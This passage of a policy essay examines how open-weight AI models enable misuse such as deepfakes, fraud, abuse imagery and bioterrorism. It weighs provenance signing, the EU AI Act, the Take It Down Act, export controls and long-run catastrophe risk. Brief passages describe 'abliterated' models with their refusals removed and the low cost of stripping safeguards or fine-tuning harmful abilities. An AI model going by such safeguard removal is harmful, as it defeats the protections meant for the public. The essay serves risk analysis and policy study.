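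Public models cause much less trouble for a system that signs genuine pictures, because it doesn't need cooperation from people who make fakes. Photographers have a reason to sign their genuine pictures, and someone with a downloaded image generator doesn't have the camera maker's key.

The signature only shows where a file came from. A person can point a certified camera at a fake on a screen or photograph a staged scene, and the signature will be valid. The devices can also have flaws. In 2025 Nikon cancelled the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer found a way to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Most often, the signed record is lost because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites remove it when they compress an upload.

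Adoption of Content Credentials has started with newer equipment. Leica began selling a camera with them in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, attach them to every photo taken with the built-in camera app. Platforms use these records mostly to label AI-generated content. TikTok reports more than 3 billion labelled videos (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). That count combines Content Credentials with invisible watermarks, detection systems and creators' own disclosures, and nobody knows how many AI videos went unlabelled. Meta labels content on Facebook and Instagram when it finds a standard marker or the user discloses that AI was used.

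Certification could harm people who don't have certified tools. Someone who films police violence on a ten-year-old phone cannot sign the recording. If newsrooms and courts come to expect signatures, they may doubt true footage from the people least able to afford a new device. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for a related problem, in which a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because the public knows that convincing fakes exist. That person could also cite a missing signature as a reason to doubt the recording.

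Signing can also endanger witnesses. A record of the time, place and device could help a government find the person who filmed a video, so witnesses need a way to leave those details out. Somebody also has to decide which makers' signatures to trust, which gives large companies an advantage over volunteers who write free camera apps.

These problems are smaller if people treat a valid signature as evidence that a recording is authentic, and a missing signature as no evidence either way. Journalists could then verify unsigned footage as they do now, by comparing it with maps, weather records and other recordings. But this is slow, and people sharing a clip online rarely do it.

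### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI systems to mark their output. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). That transitional period is now over (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

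Companies that offer AI systems under their own names (providers) must make the images, audio, video and text those systems produce detectable as AI-generated. Organisations and professionals who use the systems (deployers) must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human editor has reviewed. Hamit reports fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

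A voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes one way to comply. In most cases, providers who sign it combine digitally signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. A watermark is enough for ordinary text, which can't carry metadata. Signatories must also offer a free detector, with limited exceptions. The code leaves classifiers optional because at the time of publication they were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's standard. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

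People who want to remove a mark can use free detectors to check whether they have succeeded. The code lets providers restrict access to detectors for ordinary text, but only because the results are less reliable.

The rules only partly cover public models. Article 50 applies to complete AI systems released under open-source licences but not to a model published by itself, according to the European Commission's July guidelines (2026). A company that builds an image app on a downloaded model therefore has to mark the app's output, while the model's developer is only encouraged to help. An early draft of the code suggested that open-weight models should carry marks encoded in their weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, but the final code only encourages developers to watermark at the level of the model. It also acknowledges that software running on a user's own machine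 may be unable to keep a signing key secret.

The AI Act doesn't require people who use AI for purely personal purposes to label what they make, even when they post a deepfake on social media. Platforms that only pass on other people's content are "strongly encouraged" to keep the marks that identify it as AI-generated, but the Act doesn't require them to.

The rules should make a large share of ordinary AI content easier to identify, because most people use commercial products and don't try to remove the marks. They won't do much about people who run a public model to deceive, most of whom would ignore a broader law anyway. The rules may also lead viewers to assume that unlabelled content is real.

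Visible labels are weak protection even when they are present. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent, so people still missed most of the labelled fakes.

### Fraud in a live call

In 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. A caller can press the victim to act before anyone has time to examine a recording. An ordinary phone call carries no signed record, and a criminal using a public voice model won't add a watermark.

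Software could listen to calls and warn people about cloned voices, but false warnings could far outnumber correct ones because nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and the software catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Fewer than one warning in 100 would then be correct, and people would soon ignore the warnings.

It is more effective to verify identity without relying on the voice. An employee can hang up and call back on a number the company already has, and a company can require a second person to approve large payments. Families can agree on a password. Like other defences outside the model, these checks can work however good the voice model is, provided people follow them under pressure.

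### Persuasion that doesn't depend on a fake

A detector can indicate where a text came from, but not whether it is true or fair. A campaign can use a model to write thousands of accurate but one-sided messages, each for a particular kind of reader. Detectors are least useful for short messages, which contain little evidence of who wrote them.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not make it much less persuasive either. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, even though the participants knew they were talking to an AI. Someone could also use the same skill to spread false beliefs. In another study, conversations with AI changed people's answers to trivia questions by 17 points, compared with nine for conversations with other people. Evidence from outside the laboratory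 is limited, so nobody knows how much this persuasion changes votes or purchases.

Readers can defend themselves only as they would against a human advocate, by checking claims and hearing the other side. Platforms can also limit networks of coordinated accounts, whether people or AI write their posts.

### Intimate images

Fake sexual images harm people even when everyone knows they are fake. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2 per cent said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on photographs of their classmates. Even if the other pupils know a picture is fake, the girl in it still has to sit in class with people who have seen it.

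Proof that an image is fake can help a victim whose employer or family thinks it is real. But it doesn't undo the humiliation or stop someone from using the image to harass or blackmail her. Sexual images of children are also harmful whether they are real or AI-generated, and in many countries both are illegal.

Platforms can help by removing such images without first deciding whether they are real. After a victim or the police report a picture, a platform can store its fingerprint and block further copies, but not new pictures generated from the same photograph. Leaving sexual content out of a model's training data makes new pictures harder to produce, and Bengio and colleagues consider this increasingly effective. But people already have copies of generators that were trained on sexual content.

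## Law enforcement and pressure on those who host and sell

A platform can delete a fake sexual image, but someone with a downloaded image generator can make another the next day. The law can try to deter that person. Since the political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote about nuclear strategy around 1960, scholars have distinguished deterrence by punishment (threatening people with a penalty such as prison) from deterrence by denial (convincing them that they will fail). DNA screening and software patches can deter by denial if attackers know about them and decide not to try.

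### What punishment needs

A person who weighs the odds goes ahead with a crime when:

chance of success × gain > cost of trying + chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose a fraudster has a 50 per cent chance of stealing $10,000, so he can expect to gain $5,000. The attempt would cost him $500, and he faces a 10 per cent chance of a prison sentence that he would pay $60,000 to avoid. His expected cost is $6,500, so he doesn't try. If he switches to a model on his own computer and his chance of punishment falls to 2 per cent, his expected cost falls to $1,700 and he goes ahead. Courts would have to make the penalty almost four times as severe to deter him again. Defenders could also deter him by cutting his chance of success below 17 per cent, and they wouldn't need to know who he was.

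Few criminals calculate this carefully, and harsher sentences probably achieve even less than the formula implies. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of getting caught deters people far more than the length of the sentence. Punishment therefore deters only if the police can find the offender and the offender cares about being found.

### Tracing someone without the developer's logs

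The developer of a closed model may have a user's account, payment details and requests. Anthropic used such records to find the scientists behind the chikungunya application. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and security journal, someone who gets controlled weapons information from a publicly available model leaves little evidence that outsiders could find. Investigators can trace shipments and emails more easily. If the model runs on the user's own computer, no company has the records either.

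The police then have to work backwards from the crime. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. The police found him because Instagram had reported his account, from which he had allegedly sent such images to a 15-year-old boy. They then found the images on his laptop.

Sellers leave more evidence. Danish police led Operation Cumberland against a man who ran a website of AI-generated child abuse images, where customers paid a small sum online for a password. By February 2025 Europol, the European police agency, had counted 273 suspects, 25 arrests and 173 seized devices. The police could use the website and its customer records without help from whoever developed the generator. Tracing payments can help police with other crimes too. In 2021 the US Justice Department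 traced the ransom that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline had paid to hackers, and recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins.

Victims can also lead the police to offenders. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from the public and from internet companies, counted more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse images in 2024 and 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* notes that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. A girl who recognises the holiday photograph behind a fake may know who had a copy. This helps less if the photograph was on a public page. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that offenders can adapt a generator to a particular child with as few as 20 pictures in as little as 15 minutes.

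Someone who makes images and shows them to nobody is the hardest to catch. If Anderegg had kept his images to himself, Instagram would have had nothing to report. Prosecutors had the laptop, but in February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, because a 1969 Supreme Court ruling protects people who keep obscene material at home. The other charges stood, and prosecutors appealed.

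In February 2025 the British government tried to deal with private use by introducing an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Under such a law, an adapted model on a seized computer is evidence even if the owner has deleted every picture, but the police still need a reason to search the computer.

Generated images also make ordinary abuse cases harder to investigate and prosecute. IWF reports that offenders claim in court that genuine recordings of abuse are synthetic. Investigators may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist. IWF's analysts often recognise a synthetic image only because they already know the victim it depicts, and software detectors are too unreliable to be relied on alone.

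### The Take It Down Act

Synthetic sexual images are the best test of law enforcement against public models, because people already use such models to cause this harm. The Take It Down Act, which the United States passed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and also places duties on platforms. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the Act covers most websites and apps that let users post content.

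Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way to request removal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this part of the law. According to the FTC (2026), a platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies it knows of. Each violation can cost $53,088, so a company that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million. In May the agency sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which turn pictures of clothed people into sexual images (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026).

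The Act is much more effective against copying images than against making them. Generating an image is not an offence under the Act unless the person publishes it or threatens to. Victims have to know that an image exists before they can ask a platform to remove it, and they have to make a new request for each new picture generated from the same photograph. Before the Act passed, civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the short deadline would lead platforms to delete lawful pictures in response to false complaints, since checking takes time and deleting is safe for the platform.

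### The European ban on the tools

The European Union went further and, since 2 December 2026, has banned the sale, deployment and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the AI Act's new wording and gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

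*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that general-purpose image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as software that detects abuse. This requirement matters because some of the worst abuse came from a mainstream closed product. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, contributed to millions of sexual deepfakes. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the ban, told Entrevue that he wanted to go after the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

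Many nudify sites probably use public image generators. The ban can still apply to them, because a site that sells access to a public model is a business with a web address and customers. People who run the same model at home are harder to reach. Most of the AI Act's duties don't cover purely personal use, so these cases fall to national criminal law, which varies by country. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that AI-generated abuse images of children are not illegal in every EU country.

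On the first day of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible, according to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. One day is too short to judge a law. In San Francisco, the city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, and by the following summer ten had shut down or blocked Californian users. That took most of a year, and anyone with a public generator can open a new site.

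### Has the volume fallen?

The best counts cover AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the charity identified 8,029 realistic examples in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. These figures imply that still images fell from roughly 7,000 to 4,586, so offenders may have been switching to video.

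Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 and almost three times as many per month. But AI-generated images made up only 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF acted on in 2025.

A hotline counts only what it finds, so some of the increase could come from better searching. Better searching wouldn't affect reports from victims, though those depend on children knowing where to go. Young people in Britain made 420 reports of suspected fake images of themselves to a helpline in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB, a local child protection board.

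American figures look far more dramatic but are less informative. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing that the police could use. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for copies of known abuse images. Amazon says that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Only about 7,000 of the 2025 reports concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, although in more than 133,000 others companies did not make clear what role AI had played.

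Enforcement numbers are harder still to interpret. Britain's National Crime Agency says police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse and protect more than 1,200 children, but it doesn't separate out the cases involving AI. The 25 people arrested in Operation Cumberland were 9 per cent of the suspects identified at the time, and the investigation was continuing.

The volume has not fallen, but the figures end too early to show whether the new laws work. They end in June 2026, six weeks after the FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act and five months before the EU ban. They suggest that the older criminal laws, which already covered much of this material in Britain, were not enough to stop its growth while image generators improved.

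### Companies the law can still reach

Most people who misuse a public model rely on a company at some point, such as a hosting site, an app store or a subscription service. These companies can be identified and located, and they have something to lose, so they are far easier to deter than their customers.

Hosting sites could remove models that people have adapted for abuse, but at present they are permissive about models without safeguards. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the word "abliterated", which describes a model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Many people want such models for harmless reasons, and removing refusals is legal, so Hugging Face has little reason to take them down.

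Payment companies have more influence than any regulator over some sites. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the pornography site Pornhub after reports that it carried videos of abuse. Within days, Pornhub deleted about 10 million videos from unverified users, which made up most of its library. The Internet Watch Foundation has found subscription services that let customers generate abuse images of particular children. Card companies could stop processing payments for these services without waiting for a trial, though the services can ask for cryptocurrency instead.

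In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing adapted image generators, lost the ability to take card payments and banned models that imitate real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that people had copied more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The ban probably deterred casual users, who would no longer come across the models while browsing, but the most committed users had already saved copies.

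Pressure through payment companies also affects lawful businesses, because a card company has no duty to hear both sides. In July 2025 the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search after payment companies objected to some of them.

App stores and search engines help people find nudify apps. On the day the EU ban began, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Pressure on these companies is promising, since removing the apps may well stop most pupils who make fake nudes of a classmate, who are not going to set up an image generator themselves.

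### Export controls after publication

Governments can also try to limit who gets a model through export controls. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that these controls can still work after a model's weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints, which no longer include the developer.

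Khawam's first example is a closed developer, Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The next day Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2, which an article in Lawfare calls "the market's reply". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. No government letter could have made GLM-5.2 unavailable in the same way, because its weights were already public.

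A January 2025 American rule required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. *The open weight paradox*, a LessWrong post, points out that the rule exempted any model its developer had published. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* adds that the exemption gave developers in some countries a reason to publish. The government withdrew the rule later that year.

In 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting business with Moonshot, imposing sanctions, and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to another Lawfare article. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how such a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a modified version on a European website. The question affects many models, because roughly 40 per cent of new adapted models on Hugging Face derive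 from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The Atlantic Council wants prosecutors to concentrate on what people do with models. That approach is sensible for crimes that leave a victim and evidence, but weaker for an attack that nobody notices until it has succeeded.

The Constitution may also limit a US ban. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

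Chips and rented computers are better chokepoints because they are physical and few companies supply them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese firms renting advanced American chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that sellers now have to know who will use the computing power as well as who buys the chips. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that renting abroad supplied two fifths of China's AI computing, but warns that Chinese firms might start renting in the United States instead. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

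If officials enforce it, the rule could slow the next model like Kimi K3 and give defenders more time. It can't do anything about Kimi K3 itself, which takes far less computing power to run than Moonshot needed to train it. A cloud company could refuse to rent machines to a criminal, but only if it found out what the customer was doing.

The Chinese government has the most direct control over future open models. In October 2026 it proposed export restrictions on certain AI models, including some that rank among the world's top ten, and required exporters to register immediately. Shivam notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that access through apps and websites would remain free, so the rules could push Chinese developers towards closed models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that what counts as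 exporting is less clear for a model than for a physical product.

### The files for printed guns

Governments have tried to suppress a dangerous file before. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, published the design of the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely on a 3D printer. Within days the US State Department told the company to remove the files, since putting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. People had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies soon appeared on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site.

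Wilson complied and later sued, arguing that the files were speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let him publish. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. Wilson began selling the files to American buyers by mail instead.

The campaign kept a well-known company from offering free downloads for five years, which probably discouraged some curious people. It didn't remove the copies or stop other people from designing better guns. In 2020 a designer in Germany who called himself JStark released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can build without buying regulated gun parts. German police traced him and searched his home in 2021, and he died soon afterwards. The design stayed online, and rebels in Myanmar have built the gun to fight the military government.

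American regulators had more success with physical products. A 2022 rule treated many kits for building untraceable guns as firearms, so sellers had to add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers. By the time the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2025, Polymer80, one of the largest kit makers, had closed.

Public AI models look easier to control than gun files in some ways and harder in others. The largest models are much bigger than a gun design and need expensive machines, so fewer people can share or use them. But a model can help with many crimes, including some that need nothing physical, while a gun file describes one object. The spread of gun files was also a mild test of the law. The Liberator added little risk because most Americans who wanted a gun could buy a better one in a shop.

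### Offenders out of reach, and the cost of watching everyone

Enforcement is weakest across borders. The hackers who attacked Colonial Pipeline belonged to a gang that American officials believed was based in Russia, so recovering the money was easier than arresting anyone. If a nudify site moves to a country that won't cooperate, a European regulator can only ask search engines, app stores and payment companies to stop helping it. Differences between laws hinder enforcement even among friendly countries. Europol said the lack of national laws on AI-generated abuse images made Operation Cumberland exceptionally difficult.

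Some offenders also don't respond to the threat of punishment. A 14-year-old who undresses a classmate with an app may not know it is a crime. On hidden forums, IWF analysts read offenders' enthusiastic discussions of each new AI tool, and one offender predicted that an AI agent would soon make whole films for them. Only denying them the means can stop people who plan mass murder and don't care about arrest.

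The obvious way to catch private users is to monitor people's computers, which would affect everyone. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known abuse images before uploading them to its storage service. Security researchers objected that a government could later add other kinds of pictures to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Apple would also have needed an error-prone classifier to catch newly generated images.

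Amazon deliberately set its scanner to flag too much because it preferred false alarms to missed cases, and it acknowledged a high percentage of false positives. The scanner was checking training data, so the mistaken reports mainly wasted NCMEC's time. If it had been checking family photographs, each false alarm could have sent the police to an innocent person's home.

Closer monitoring by cloud companies has a similar drawback. A company that watched its customers closely enough to notice someone redesigning a virus could also read a hospital's patient records.

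## Harms that later adaptation cannot repair

Many of the defences described so far were responses to earlier failures. Carmakers added crumple zones after decades of road deaths, and Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP only after WannaCry had begun to spread. Sceptics of adaptation accept this record, but they point out that society survived those failures and had time to respond, which might not be the case with a dangerous model that anyone can download.

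Some losses are permanent at any scale. Deaths can't be reversed, and nobody has removed the Covid-19 virus from circulation. Societies usually absorb such losses and protect themselves better next time, but that doesn't help if the first loss destroys the society or if the same model keeps causing losses for decades.

### A first disaster too large to learn from

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one mainly through luck, and he notes that they cannot un-invent a technology.

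Nick Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making one takes rare material and large factories, but physicists did not know that in advance. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, a few people would have done it, and cities would probably not have survived.

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. In today's world, the police cannot reliably stop people before they act, countries often fail to cooperate, and a few people would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly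 for it.

A public model is not a black ball by itself, because its user still needs materials and skill. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The cult had money and trained scientists, but the attack killed only 13 people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Toner was answering, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could help a similar group kill far more by guiding it through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading the pathogen.

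Engineered microbes are the most likely cause of harm on the scale Bostrom describes. Newsweek's *How the U.S.-China rivalry could help terrorists wipe out the human race* describes a report that calls them the only existing weapons that could threaten humanity and that terrorists might plausibly make and release on their own. The report adds that such an attack would take a great deal of expertise, and that governments would also have to respond badly.

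Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects a smaller disaster to come before a catastrophic one. He observes that governments hate preparing for threats but react strongly after an attack, as they did after 11 September 2001. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it 1,000 times as effective. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one, so an attack twice as effective would kill very few people. Alexander expects governments to ban open weights after such an attack, long before anyone could wipe out a town.

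Alexander also gives the best objection to his own argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the time AI gives attackers a little help and the time it gives them a lot. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles the effectiveness of attacks every four months. Going from twice to 1,000 times as effective then takes about nine doublings, or three years. If someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt, and so a warning, in that time is 1 − exp(−3/5), or 45 per cent. If AI also makes attempts more common, as Alexander expects, and they come once a year on average, the chance is 95 per cent.

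A warning helps only if the reaction to it works. A ban would stop the next release but leave the model behind the first attack in public hands, so Alexander's argument holds only if that model is just slightly dangerous. Capability doesn't always grow in small steps, and AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in a single month. Reactions also fade. Congress tightened the rules on holding dangerous pathogens within a year of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Covid-19 killed millions, yet the United States has since closed its programme for better vaccines against it.

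### Bostrom's remedy and its costs

Bostrom sees four possible protections against a black ball: holding back dangerous technologies, changing what people want, policing that stops nearly every attempt in advance, and much stronger global governance. He doubts the first two would be enough. To illustrate the third, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would check the recordings, and officers would review anything suspicious and intervene.

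Bostrom acknowledges that a government with such a system could crush all opposition and might never lose power, and that building the system is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. For the same reason, Toner objects to members of the AI safety movement who propose what she calls "totalitarian surveillance" as a long-term answer.

The system would also flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass murder, and the AI catches all 100 but also flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag 800,000 innocent people, and only about one flag in 8,000 would be correct.

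Governments also could not build this surveillance in time. Every country would have to take part, because an attacker could run a public model in any country that refused. Surveillance on this scale is a form of adaptation, and probably the slowest one, while open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months.

Governments can watch a few critical purchases without watching everyone. The new American rules on synthetic DNA make suppliers check orders and customers, which reveals little about anyone else's life. This works as long as the attack depends on something that few companies sell. Bostrom's worst case is a weapon made from ordinary materials, and critics of his remedy, mass surveillance, have not offered an equally strong alternative for that case.

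### Thirty years of public weights

Even a modest yearly risk becomes large if it lasts long enough. Suppose that people using a particular public model have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that they cause at least one in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If defences halve the yearly risk every year, the 30-year total is about 2 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the table shows how much the total depends on how the yearly risk changes over time.

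| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe within 30 years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 26% |
| Halves every year | 2% |
| Stays at 1% for four years, then halves every year | 5% |
| Halves every five years | 7% |
| Halves every year for ten years, then returns to 1% | 20% |
| Doubles every ten years | 63% |

When the risk halves every year, nearly nine tenths of the total risk comes in the first three years, so early defences matter most. Each year of delay at the start adds about one percentage point to the total. In the fifth row, a country builds excellent defences and then stops paying for them, and its total risk is ten times that of a country that keeps paying.

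Halving a risk every year is difficult but not unheard of. After the United States licensed a measles vaccine in 1963, reported cases fell by more than 90 per cent in five years. Software defences could improve nearly as fast where updates install automatically, and an old model becomes less useful to hackers once developers have fixed the flaws it can find. By contrast, advice on making a known virus will be as accurate in 30 years as it is today, so the risk falls only if screening, vaccines or ventilation improve.

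Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise estimates of AI catastrophe and argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. The criticism fairly applies to the 1 per cent figure, which nobody has measured. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the 30-year total. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the model is harmless and a 10 per cent chance that its yearly risk is 10 per cent. The average risk in the first year is still 1 per cent, but the 30-year total is only about 10 per cent, and each year without harm makes it more likely that the model is harmless.

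Years without a disaster can mislead people too. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A decade without an engineered pandemic is good evidence about that decade's models and attackers, but weaker evidence about the next decade if the public models have improved.

### Small increases that add up

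The 30-year example follows one model, but developers publish new ones every few months, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up. If three releases a year each made an attack 5 per cent more likely, defenders would have to cut the risk by 14 per cent a year to offset the increase.

One remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the models that were public in January 2026, instead of with the latest rival. This measures the total added risk, but developers would still argue over who may use up the permitted amount. The tenth developer would have to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to the nine before it, and if a competitor then published an equivalent, withholding it would have protected nobody. A fixed baseline therefore works only if most developers observe it, which probably requires a law or an agreement between governments.

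The total risk may also stop growing without any rule. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, argues that companies publish expensive models because of overinvestment in AI, the prestige of openness, loose regulation and the lead held by OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese laboratory that overtook the American companies would have much less reason to publish. This is plausible, and China's proposed export rules also suggest it. But an end to open releases would stop the risk from rising without lowering it.

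### Several threats at once

In Toner's worst case, economic disruption, international turmoil, several new kinds of misuse and the possible loss of control over AI all come within a few years. If that happens, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances".

The threats could well arrive together because a single general-purpose model can help with hacking, fraud and biology. When its developer publishes the weights, defenders in all these fields lose their remaining time to prepare on the same day. The damage from one attack can also weaken the response to another. If WannaCry had struck English hospitals in April 2020 instead of May 2017, doctors would have lost access to their computers at the height of the first wave of Covid-19.

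Even without an attacker, a delay in one service can hold up others. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights stayed delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

In Toner's favour, different people build different defences. A company that screens DNA orders doesn't slow down a programmer repairing a browser. She lists local governments, start-ups and individuals among those who can act without waiting for an international agreement. Some preparations, such as backup systems and spare hospital beds, also help with many threats.

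Money and political attention are harder to share. Protection benefits everyone a little, so each company or government has reason to leave the cost to others. Bengio and colleagues compare $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 with small public programmes for resilience, such as British grants worth up to £4 million in total. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that also covers other causes. Bengio and colleagues also find little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI risks, so governments cannot easily tell which to fund first.

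### Models that improve after release

A developer's tests measure what a model can do when it is released. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for a task or letting it use more computing power on each answer. Anyone who has the weights can apply these techniques too. If a new one suddenly made public models much better at hacking, as Toner fears, defenders would have no adaptation buffer, because attackers could use it immediately on models they already had.

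In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper said that removing a model's safeguards or strengthening its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most.

Alexander writes that the owner of a public model can use it "but not improve upon it". He means that the owner cannot train its successor, which takes far more computing power than most people can afford. A small group can still make a public model better at one task, but is unlikely to bring it up to the level of the best later models.

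Developers can test for some of this in advance. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be harmful and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Such a test covers only the techniques known at the time. Removing hazardous material from the training data gives longer protection. According to Bengio and colleagues, it can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as safeguards added afterwards. However, it may also remove useful knowledge, and a user can still give the model the missing papers to read.

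Defenders can also use new techniques, and closed models benefit from them. This helps defenders most in software, where they can search for the same flaws as attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

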